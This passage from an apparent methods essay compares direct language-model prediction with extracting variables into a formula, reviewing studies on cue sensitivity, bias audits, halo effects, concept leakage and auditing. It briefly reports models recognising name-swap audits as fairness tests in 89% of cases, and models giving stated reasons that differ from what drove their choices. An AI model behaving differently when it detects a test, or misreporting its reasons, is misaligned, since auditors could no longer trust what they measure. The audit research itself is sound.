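| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 → 0.584 | at least 32 | 0.704 → 0.761 | at least 47 |
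| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 → 0.475 | at least 38 | 0.708 → 0.721 | at least 22 |

In Regensburg, the swap lowered ClaMPAPP's accuracy by about four percentage points and that of the direct models by 11 to 24. In Düsseldorf, it again lowered ClaMPAPP's accuracy by about four points, but raised that of the direct models. At both hospitals, the swap led GPT-5.5, o3-pro and Claude to diagnose appendicitis more often. This raised their accuracy in Düsseldorf, where 76% of the children had appendicitis, and lowered it in Regensburg, where 43% did. The improvement in Düsseldorf therefore did not come from lower sensitivity to order.

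When Llama made the diagnosis itself, the swap changed at least 38 predictions in Regensburg and at least 22 in Düsseldorf. When Llama only extracted variables for ClaMPAPP, the swap changed at least 13 predictions at each hospital.

These figures favour extraction, but the test did not hold the facts perfectly fixed, because Llama wrote the swapped notes afresh and may have introduced new errors. The researchers did not also rewrite the notes in their original order, so we can't tell how many predictions would have changed from rewriting alone. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the totals, so the true number of changed predictions could be higher in every case. The Düsseldorf comparison is especially doubtful for ClaMPAPP, because its original figures there may come from a formula applied directly to the table.

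A method that changes fewer predictions can still lose more balanced accuracy. Taken at face value, ClaMPAPP's Düsseldorf results include 11 extra false alarms among only 71 children without appendicitis. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.58, a larger drop than any direct model had at that hospital.

### Typing errors, stray passages and past cases

Most cue-change experiments test only direct prediction. In an influential early one, *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patient messages in nine ways, including typing errors, extra spaces and dramatic language, while keeping the clinical content. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or have a test. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, advice to manage at home rose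 by 7% to 9%, and slang and dramatic expressions had the largest effect. In follow-up work, the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentages don't describe current models.

Newer models remain sensitive to other kinds of text. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave models 24 workplace decisions, each with a cautious option, such as trying a procedure on a small scale first, and a less cautious one. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option 41% of the time. This fell to under 1% when it first read an account of trouble, such as defects or delays, and rose to 83% when it first read an account of things going well. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the account of trouble lowered the rate from 50% to under 1%.

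Some of that shift may be defensible, since a story of failure may be a fair reason for caution. The errors in Zheng and colleagues' second test are harder to defend. Five open models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after reading reviews about features that weren't on the list, such as packaging. The reviews more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17, so being mentioned mattered more than whether the review was positive or negative. In the workplace test, a reminder to read critically reduced the effect of bad accounts by about 37% but did not reduce the effect of good ones.

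With extraction plus a fixed rule, the model would record each product's price and specifications, and ordinary code would pick the cheapest product that qualified. A review could then distort the choice only by leading the model to record a wrong price or specification.

Past cases can also sway a direct prediction. Some systems that decide refund requests retrieve similar cases and show them to the model with their recorded decisions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, changed only those decisions. In one example, a customer had played a computer game for three hours, over the two-hour limit for a guaranteed refund, before an update removed a feature that the seller had advertised. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six attempts when three past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when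 the same cases were marked "approve".

Across 65 such requests, switching the recorded decisions raised approval by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Yao and colleagues had chosen requests on which DeepSeek wavered, so approval rates would probably change less on clear-cut requests. The past cases were also near-copies of the new request. With near-copies of a different request, switching the decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 9 points instead of 43.

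The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When shown past cases without their decisions, DeepSeek approved new requests 26 percentage points less often if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, possibly because the new request looked weak by comparison. The drop was about the same size for requests that human annotators would approve (25 points) as for those they would deny (23 points), so it did not mainly reduce mistaken approvals.

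A fitted formula's weights also come from past decisions, but from all of them at once. Three wrong decisions among several thousand would hardly change the weights, and any change would apply equally to every new request.

### Names, hobbies and list order

Cues to a person's ethnicity or sex matter most in decisions about jobs, loans and medical care. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such cues still have an effect after an employer removes names. They took 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, while keeping the qualifications the same.

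Eighteen models compared each variant with the original résumé, which lacked the added section. On average, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Variants suggesting a Chinese man did best most often, and those suggesting Indian candidates did worst. In a smaller test where only the listed language differed, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the gap. The average rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points, with mixed effects across models.

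The models also scored every résumé from 1 to 100. If they had ignored the added section, all versions for a given job would have tied for the top score. Instead, a typical group had a top-scoring résumé for only about 30% of jobs. An employer who shortlists only the top scorers would therefore exclude people over very small differences.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reached a different result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, an audit of hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using applications that differed only in the name. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without this correction, 36 tests at the usual 5% level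 would produce about two false positives by chance.

Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added artificial disparities to the rankings and checked whether their analysis detected them. It measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. After collecting more data on hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty larger than about a twentieth of a place. For lending and triage, penalties of more than a tenth of a place remain possible.

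The researchers also had to disguise the test. When the models ranked four identical applications with different names, they declared a tie every time and described the request as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The useful comparisons came from groups that mixed stronger and weaker applications, where the models rarely described the request that way unprompted.

List order is irrelevant to whether someone should be hired, but its effect was at least comparable to that of names. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places. In standardised units, this effect was 0.094 and the largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

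The two studies used different cues, models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. A name is a weaker signal than a section full of languages and hobbies. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions about personalization and bias. Explicit labels can have large effects. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often when the patient was labeled LGBTQIA+.

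Even recent models differ widely in how often their answers change. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, adding demographic details to requests about dental X-rays changed the diagnosis in 3% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7% for GPT-5.4 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that passes a test with names may therefore fail one with other cues, and a new model needs its own test.

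Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories had almost no effect on language models' decisions. Across eight models and decisions in healthcare, finance and education, the stories shifted approval by the equivalent of less than 0.2 percentage points at an approval rate near 50%. They cite studies of people in comparable situations that found effects equivalent to roughly 15 to 36 points. The models did respond to relevant facts, giving the right answer in 82% of cases where one had changed.

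Each of these decisions came with an explicit rule, such as a minimum credit score, so the model had little to weigh. This fits the idea that irrelevant cues harm decisions most when a model has to weigh evidence without a rule. But Zheng and colleagues' product task also had an explicit rule, and the reviews still led the models to wrong decisions.

### Recognising a fact but not using it

A direct prediction can also go wrong when the model has read the facts correctly. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses scenarios in which two sources disagree. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. In separate requests, 13 models said which source had the better record and which report they accepted. The researchers then swapped the records. A model that relied on the records should have switched to the other report.

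| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the records on its choice | Effect of text order on its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 point | 44 points |

Qwen3.5-27B nearly always identified the more reliable source, but this hardly affected its choice, which depended heavily on the order of the text. Like Einhorn's pathologists, it identified useful information that its overall judgement did not reflect. GPT-6 Sol's choices made full use of the sources' records and did not depend on the order, so the weakness isn't common to all language models. A formula with a variable for each source's record would always give that record the same weight, wherever it appeared in the text.

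Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence. In one version, they restated the relevant facts after the scenario. In another, they added irrelevant structured text of the same length.

| Effect of text order on the choice | Original scenario | Irrelevant structure added | Facts restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.8 points | 16.0 points | 6.6 points |
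| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.7 points | 11.7 points | 3.3 points |

Restating the facts improved results the most, but irrelevant structure produced about three-quarters of that improvement in the first model and two-thirds in the second. Without that control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from restating the facts. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, restating the facts instead increased the order effect by about ten points.

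Restatement also gave the sources' records more influence. Swapping the records moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 26 points instead of 1, and Qwen3.6-27B's by 14 instead of 5. When the researchers organised the facts into a table-like record and added a written rule for weighing them, the effects rose to 64 and 65 points. A builder who wants to keep direct prediction could have an extractor list the facts, then give the model that list and a rule for weighing them alongside the file. The 9B model's results are a reason to test this on the chosen model first.

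### Cues that change the variables

Extraction protects against irrelevant cues only to the extent that the extractor ignores them, which it often does when extracting stated facts. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (2026) describes heart reports with typing errors that caused a search for fixed text patterns to fail. Language models still recognised the measurements and corrected the errors.

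Impressions are more vulnerable to irrelevant details. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had a model read two business descriptions and record which business was more likely to succeed. They added one sentence naming a backer and repeated the question 20 times for each name. Compared with naming Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors, naming the investor Peter Thiel shifted the model's answers by 12.7 percentage points, and naming Elon Musk shifted them by 13.2.

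If a cue made the model wrongly record the trait in the earlier example as present in 13% of cases instead of 3%, the average predicted risk would rise by 0.13 × 20.6 = 2.7 points, and 130 patients in 1,000 would have the wrong predicted risk. The tester could still find these patients, and see which variable the cue changed, by comparing the variables extracted from the two versions of each file. In ordinary use, each file has only one version, so this comparison isn't possible. A recorded value of "likely to succeed: yes" looks the same whether it reflects the business or, in a form of concept leakage, the fame of its backer.

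Camuffo and colleagues used only one pair of businesses, so the 13 points may not apply to other texts. They also asked for something close to an overall rating, which a name can influence more easily than the answer to "How many employees does the company have?"

The wording of the builder's prompt can affect the codings more than anything in the file. Asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of a founder shifted the same codings by 85 points. The wording is easier to control than the file, because the builder can fix it once and use it for every case, including the past cases used to set the formula's weights.

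Narrow questions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Asking each question in a separate request doesn't hide the famous name from the model, because every request still includes the whole file. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which models judged answers against fully objective criteria and still favoured their own model family, accepting as many as half of that family's wrong answers.

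Withholding the cue is a stronger precaution. The builder can replace names with neutral labels before extraction, or extract the stated facts first and then ask the model, in a second request containing only those facts, to grade an impression. Removing names may not be enough. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, models still identified the candidates' ethnicity almost perfectly from anonymised résumés, mainly from the languages listed.

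### Who decides that a cue is irrelevant

All of these tests depend on classifying the cue correctly, and several of the classifications are debatable. A famous backer can bring a start-up money, customers and publicity, so the backer's name may be a good reason to expect success. The name is irrelevant only if the variable is meant to describe the quality of the business idea. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that membership of a robotics club may indicate a useful skill as well as a candidate's sex. Chun and Elkins note that a hardship story may contain evidence of financial trouble that a lender should consider, and they wrote their own stories to avoid this.

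Typing errors can be relevant to the prediction. If a patient who normally writes carefully sends a garbled message during a chest infection, the errors may be a sign of new confusion, which adds one point to the CURB-65 score.

"Irrelevant" can mean that a cue doesn't help to predict the outcome, or that the decision-maker has no right to use it. A builder with data on past outcomes can test whether a cue helps by adding it to the formula as a variable and checking whether predictions improve on held-back cases. Data can't settle whether the decision-maker has a right to use the cue. For example, an employer might be legally or morally barred from considering a candidate's first language even if it predicts sales figures. The people responsible for the decision, such as the clinicians or the employer and its lawyers, should make that judgement. They should list the cues before anyone runs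 the test, so that a tester can't drop an awkward cue after seeing the results.

In extraction plus formula, the builder makes most of these judgements when writing the schema, because any detail left out is treated as irrelevant in every case. In direct prediction, the model can treat the same detail differently from one file to the next. The schema is easier to inspect, but a cue-change test can make its omissions look like strengths. Deleting "retired concert pianist" from the pneumonia note leaves the CURB-65 total at three, and so does deleting "Last chemotherapy nine days ago". If the tester has wrongly listed the chemotherapy as irrelevant too, the formula passes both times. Clinicians reading whole notes should therefore choose the relevant facts to change, because a list copied from the schema would never include the chemotherapy.

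## Auditing a prediction and the variables behind it

Cue-change tests show how a method behaves across many files, but a patient, applicant or regulator usually wants to know where one particular prediction came from and whether it is right.

### Correcting one variable

Suppose a hospital predicts death from pneumonia with a formula that has three yes-or-no variables. An 81-year-old man gets a risk of 43%, and his son disputes it. The (invented) note reads:

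> Cough for five days. Muddled in the evenings for the past year, no change according to son. Breathing rate 32, urea 9.1.

The formula starts from odds of 0.05. New confusion multiplies the odds by 3, urea above 7 by 2, and a breathing rate of 30 or more by 2.5. Written with logarithms, as a logistic regression, it is

log-odds = −3.00 + 1.10 × confusion + 0.69 × urea + 0.92 × breathing

where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The auditor compares each recorded value with the note.

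| Variable | Recorded | Supporting words | Auditor's finding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New confusion | yes | "Muddled in the evenings" | Wrong: a year old and unchanged | 1.10, corrected to 0 |
| Urea above 7 | yes | "urea 9.1" | Right | 0.69 |
| Breathing rate 30 or more | yes | "Breathing rate 32" | Right | 0.92 |

With the recorded values, the log-odds are −0.29, which means odds of 0.75 and a risk of 43%. With the value for confusion corrected, the log-odds are −1.39, the odds 0.25 and the risk 20%. The misreading added 23 percentage points to the predicted risk. If the hospital considers intensive care for everyone above 30%, the correction changes the decision.

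The audit fully explains how the number was produced, but it doesn't show that the number is a good prediction. Only outcomes from other patients can show whether confusion triples the odds. The auditor also has to accept the note as written.

The corrected risk may also be slightly off, because weights fitted to extracted values already account for some misreading. In the earlier example of an error-prone extractor, the formula gives 12.6% to everyone recorded as lacking the trait, but the risk is 10% for someone confirmed by a manual check to lack it. A hospital that corrects many values by hand needs a second set of weights for checked cases. It should also check some low-risk patients at random, since families rarely dispute a reassuring prediction.

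### Reasons, reruns and altered notes

Suppose a language model reads the same note and outputs "43%" directly. The auditor can prompt it for reasons. If new confusion is among them, the auditor has found a likely misreading, but that reason may not have affected the prediction.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) measured how often a model's stated reason for a choice differs from the reason inferred from its choices. Four small language models chose between pairs of options described by four properties. In one task, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. After each choice, the model named the property that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices and used it to work out which property had contributed most to each new choice.

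The regressions predicted 80% of the new choices, so the models weighed the properties fairly consistently. But the property a model named matched the one that contributed most in the regression in only 61% of cases. The two methods disagreed more often when the two largest contributions were close together (42% of cases) than when they were far apart (11%). In 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni removed one property and asked the model again. Removing the regression's top property changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the property the model had named.

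A stated reason is therefore worth checking by changing the fact it cites and rerunning the model. For the pneumonia patient, the auditor could replace the sentence about muddled evenings with "no confusion". If the prediction fell from 43% to 20%, that would show that the sentence mattered in this note. It would not show how much confusion affects predictions for other patients, or whether it mattered here only in combination with the man's age.

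Rerunning the model on an unchanged note shows how much its answer varies at random, but not whether the answer is right. Sunkavalli (2026) found this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit (its hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection). Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine models met a common standard of reproducibility with a single run and the other three needed two, but the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it.

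### Weights inferred from a model's scores

An auditor with access to the model can also fit a regression to its judgements, as Goldberg did with psychologists. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), at the freelancing company Malt, did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of properties such as experience, skills, daily rate and name. They paired each with 16 project descriptions and had the model rate the chance of hiring on a ten-point scale. Because the properties varied independently, each regression weight shows the average effect of changing one property.

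| Difference from a well-matched candidate | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work, but the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | close to zero |

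The audit showed that Gemini marked candidates down for charging less than the client had offered, a policy that a client might not want. In its explanations, Gemini treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience.

The weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the sum still missed a typical score by about 0.4 points (1.3 × √0.10), which is more than the 0.3-point penalty for slightly different skills. The weights describe Gemini's general policy well, but they can't fully explain one disputed candidate's score. They also cover only the properties that the researchers varied.

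Names had a near-zero effect overall, but the other properties counted differently depending on the name. For men with Arabic-sounding names, the penalty for having no track record was 0.07 points larger, and the penalty for too little experience was 0.07 points smaller. These men also scored 0.03 points lower when everything else matched perfectly. An Arabic-named man with no track record would therefore score about 0.09 points below an otherwise identical man with a European name. If he had too little experience instead, he would score about 0.05 points above his European-named counterpart. Women lost more than men for charging too little and less for charging too much.

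These gaps are tiny compared with the penalty for inexperience, though they could decide between two close candidates. In a preliminary test where Gemini ranked candidates side by side, demographic properties had more influence. A regression formula can apply different weights to different groups only if the builder adds a term for it, and an auditor would see that term. But the extractor could still grade the same experience differently depending on the candidate's name.

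### Whether the variable matches its definition

The pneumonia audit relied on the schema's definition of "new confusion". An extractor may have been using another one.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the definitions they are given by attaching definitions to the wrong labels, as if the definition of a march appeared under "rally". For news reports of protests, the small open model Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in 11% of cases and kept to the labels' original meanings in 56%. With 49 categories of party policy, the figures were 3% and 30%. Further training on human-labelled texts increased reliance on the original meanings and did not reliably improve the use of the definitions.

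Schemas often depart from ordinary usage in small ways, such as excluding long-standing dementia from "confusion", though no builder would define a rally as a march. Larger models may follow definitions better. Solved examples can also help if they follow the same definition. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples in the prompt to match the swapped definitions, the models followed the new meanings much more often.

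Different models can also produce different values for a variable from the same definition. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models the same instructions for scoring managers' answers in 1,946 calls with financial analysts. Across 13 measures, the average rank correlation between models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity.

Vague definitions explained only part of the disagreement. Agreement was only 0.23 even on a measure with an explicit rule, which was to count the names, dates, amounts and other specific words and divide by the total number of words. The models had no tools, and the answers averaged 3,900 words per call, so ordinary code is better suited to this count. For some measures, the choice of model reversed the estimated link with share prices. Newer models agreed more closely, but substantial disagreement remained.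 A weight fitted to one model's "integrity" scores therefore may not suit another's.

### Halo effects

An irrelevant detail, such as the famous backer's name in Camuffo and colleagues' test, can start a halo effect. Sunkavalli looked for one in the essay scores, which covered five separate writing skills. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so the scores would correlate even without a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for each essay's quality, each judge's harshness and each skill's difficulty, then correlated what the model left unexplained. The mean residual correlation was .264, with a range of .15 to .49 across individual language models.

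The comparison with trained human raters came out differently depending on the essays.

| Comparison | Language models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Portuguese essays, people on English ones | mean .264 | .00 to .07 on one set, .26 on another |
| Both on the first English set | median .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Both on the second English set | median .37 | .53 and .59 |

The preregistered comparison, in the first row, suggested that the models had more halo than people. Sunkavalli added the other two comparisons after a reviewer questioned the use of different essays, and both gave the opposite result. Even the human figures changed when Sunkavalli recalculated them together with the models' scores. Sunkavalli therefore considers the question unresolved, and a figure such as .264 means little outside the study that produced it.

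Scoring each skill in a separate request roughly halved the halo, from a median of .31 to .16 across six cheaper models. Rao and Callison-Burch had found that separate requests seldom made much difference to accuracy. In an audit, separate requests may be useful mainly because they make each score depend less on the others.

A builder with human scores can test for halo directly. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) proposes a measure called CorrGap. To test grammar scores, for example, the builder separates essays whose grammar is in line with their other qualities from essays whose grammar is not, such as one at the 90th percentile for grammar and the 40th, on average, for everything else. Halo pulls grammar scores towards the other qualities, so it distorts them most in the second group. CorrGap is the difference between the two groups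 in how well the model's grammar scores correlate with the human ones.

### Concept leakage

Halo is one cause of concept leakage, in which a variable carries information about the outcome beyond what it is meant to measure. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy findings such as tumour grade, which records how aggressive the cells look. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the system has no variable for spread. If its training rewards correct recommendations, it may learn to record a higher grade whenever the cancer has spread.

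This undermines the kind of audit described above. A pathologist who finds grade 3 recorded for a grade 2 tumour will correct it. The correction also deletes the system's only record of the spread, so the recommendation may get worse.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the extracted variable with the true one:

leakage = max(0, I(extracted, outcome) / H(outcome) − I(true, outcome) / H(outcome))

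H is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the variable is known. The earlier example of 1,000 cases, in which 300 have the trait, gives these results:

| Version of the variable | Risk if present | Risk if absent | Uncertainty removed | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trait | 40% | 10% | 11.7% | |
| Extracted, ordinary errors | 33.2% | 12.6% | 5.7% | 0 |
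| Extracted, errors that depend on the outcome | 39.5% | 8.4% | 13.9% | 0.022 |

Ordinary misreading makes a variable less informative. If the extracted values predict the outcome better than the true values do, the extra information must come from something other than the variable itself.

A score of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because ordinary errors can cancel its effect. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring how much the extracted value adds to what the true value already shows about the outcome. In the example, 10% of the 700 cases that lack the trait have the outcome. With ordinary errors, that rate is the same whatever the extractor recorded. With errors that depend on the outcome, the rate is 25% among cases wrongly recorded as having the trait and 8% among the rest. They tested their measure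 only on artificial data, where it generally tracked the leakage they had built in. Both measures require known outcomes and true values for a sample of cases.

An audit needs to test more than the accuracy of the variables. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that the accuracy of variables in image classifiers was not strongly related to their quality on other tests. They illustrate leakage, where a variable carries information beyond what its name describes, with a variable called "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the classifier identify men.

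Most of this research concerns neural networks that learn the variables and the outcomes together. A ready-made language model doesn't go through that training, but hindsight, halo and an outcome-driven search for variables can also cause leakage. Recording yes-or-no values instead of probabilities leaves less room for leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat yes-or-no values as free of leakage if the system learned them separately from the outcome, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found some leakage even under that condition.

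By contrast, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that lists of variables are nearly always incomplete, and that a system limited to them may be too inaccurate to be useful. In a test on identifying bird species from photographs, a system limited to 22 named features was right 48% of the time. A system that also used 500 unnamed values was right 73% of the time and recognised the named features almost as well.

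Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the listed variables lack and the information about each listed variable stays in its own identifiable place. Correcting one variable then changes only the information about that variable. Training the system to predict well when someone has supplied the correct values of the variables encourages both conditions. Without such training, some leaky systems hardly improved when people corrected those values.

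In the cancer example, the second condition would let the pathologist correct the grade without erasing the information about the spread, but nobody could say what the unnamed values contained. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is then partial, but replies that a system without leakage can't fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list either. That reply is weak for a simple formula like CURB-65, which leaves out chemotherapy but whose steps to a score of three anyone can trace exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga also doesn't try to rebut the concern that leaked shortcuts may fail when conditions change.

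### New versions of the model

An audit can go out of date when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score (scale of 0 to 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

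All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed. The provider also cut off Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

These shifts affect a formula even when its weights are fixed. If the five skill scores were its variables, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would lower each by about 27 points on average, and the predictions would change even though the essays and weights stayed the same. Facts copied from the text, such as "urea 9.1", should be less affected than scores that depend on the model's judgment.

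Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100 essays. Adjusting each version's scores to match those of 100 human-scored essays removed the 133-point drop on average, usually to within 13 points, but individual scores remained unreliable. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before adjustment. After adjustment, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

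### Rules written as code

A language model can also write the rules once, as ordinary code that then makes each prediction without the model. Mahesh and colleagues' rules for screening founders work this way. The rule about a top-50 university and an earlier company sale, for example, is a short Python expression. It gives the same answer for the same founder every time, and an auditor can read it, change it and rerun it on all 4,500 founders in seconds.

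Mahesh and colleagues require that the founders a rule matches succeed more often than average, that the difference be statistically significant, and that the rule match between 1% and 50% of founders. Yet the strongest rule they list from the second round, based on experience in cybersecurity, matches only 17 founders, of whom 10 succeeded, well below their minimum of 45 matches. An auditor can discover this by counting the matches, which would be much harder if the same preference were implicit in a model's direct predictions.

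Code can also be consistently wrong. The university rule uses a function that converts a ranking from text to a number. If that function turned a missing ranking into 0, the rule would treat every unranked university as one of the top 50.

The method needs data that are already in named fields, so a case note still has to go through an extractor first.

### What to log

None of these audits is possible later unless the builder keeps the right records at the time of the prediction.

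| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The text exactly as the model received it | Staff may have edited the file since |
| The full prompt, including definitions and examples | Small changes in wording can change the values |
| The exact model version, settings and date | A provider may change the model behind the same name |
| Every variable, with its supporting words and any manual correction | The auditor can find misread values |
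| The weights or code, and the resulting prediction | The auditor can repeat the calculation |

If the provider withdraws the model, an auditor can still check the variables logged for the formula against the note, correct them and recompute the risk. With a direct prediction, the auditor still has the logged note, answer and any stated reasons, but cannot rerun the model to test them.

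## Facts the formula has no place for, and mixed designs

A formula can't use a fact for which it has no variable, as CURB-65 can't use the pneumonia patient's chemotherapy. Meehl took this weakness seriously, although he thought people should nearly always follow the formula. In a 1957 article he imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. It gives a probability of, say, 90%, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard the formula.

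A broken-leg fact is rare, so past cases contain too few examples to estimate a weight for it. It is also easy to verify and nearly settles the outcome by itself. Meehl advised overruling the formula when a fact is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom, because he expected clinicians to find such exceptions far too often. A headache or a quarrel might also keep the professor at home, but overruling the formula every time one occurs will usually make the predictions worse.

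### Why free text makes the problem worse

The clerk who filled in a form for an early formula might never have heard about the broken leg. A language model used as an extractor reads the whole note, including both the urea result and a sentence such as "family has agreed to comfort care only", but it returns values only for the variables in the schema. ClaMPAPP's summary for the doctor draws on the same variables as its formula, so a decisive fact without a variable would probably be missing from the summary too.

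Free text also offers far more possible reasons to make an exception. Suppose a note can mention any of 200 unusual facts, each of which independently appears in one note in 200. About 63% of notes would then mention at least one (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A reader looking for exceptions would therefore find a possible one in most notes, although few of these facts are decisive.

### An "anything else" field

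The simplest remedy is an extra field in which the extractor quotes any fact that would greatly change the prediction but that no variable covers. A reviewer would then see the chemotherapy, but the formula still couldn't use it, because the field contains text. Turning the field into a yes-or-no variable doesn't work well, because every quoted fact would get the same weight, even though recent chemotherapy raises the risk of death and "X-ray belongs to another patient" may lower it.

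False alarms are a further problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files contain a decisive fact, and the extractor finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990. That produces 99 false alarms, so only 9 of the 108 flags (8%) are real. A reviewer who finds nothing in eleven out of twelve flags may soon stop reading them.

The field is more useful as a source of new variables. If chemotherapy appears in 40 of the first 1,000 files, it is common enough to add to the schema, perhaps grouped with other causes of a weakened immune system.

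### Overrides that leave a record

The builder can instead let the language model change the formula's prediction, as long as the model logs each change. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, describe a system that does this for daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route. TimesFM, a forecasting model that works from past sales, produces a baseline that nobody can edit. A language-model agent revises a copy, where it can scale or replace the forecast for chosen dates but must record its evidence and confidence for every change.

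They tested the system over 126 days that included four holidays. The published averages make it possible to separate the 20 days in the holiday windows from the rest. The last row shows Prophet, an older forecasting program that they gave holiday information.

| Average error (arbitrary units) | 20 holiday days | 106 other days |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM baseline | 558 | 204 |
| Baseline with overrides | 85 | 205 |
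| Prophet | 342 | 153 |

The overrides removed most of the holiday error and left the other days almost unchanged. But Prophet did better on ordinary days, so its average error over the whole period (183) was about the same as the revised forecast's (186). Holidays are also a poor example of a broken leg because they return every year. For Spring Festival, the agent based its forecast on sales from the previous year's festival, which a few lines of code could also have done.

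A system can also learn from its earlier overrides. In *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026), GPT-5 mini adjusted forecasts of electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales. The base forecast used only past values of the series. GPT-5 mini judged whether each outside variable, such as expected wind power, should push the forecast up or down, then chose the size of the adjustment. Once the real figures arrived, it proposed four alternative judgements. The system stored the best judgement for later use only if the resulting adjustment would have beaten the base forecast.

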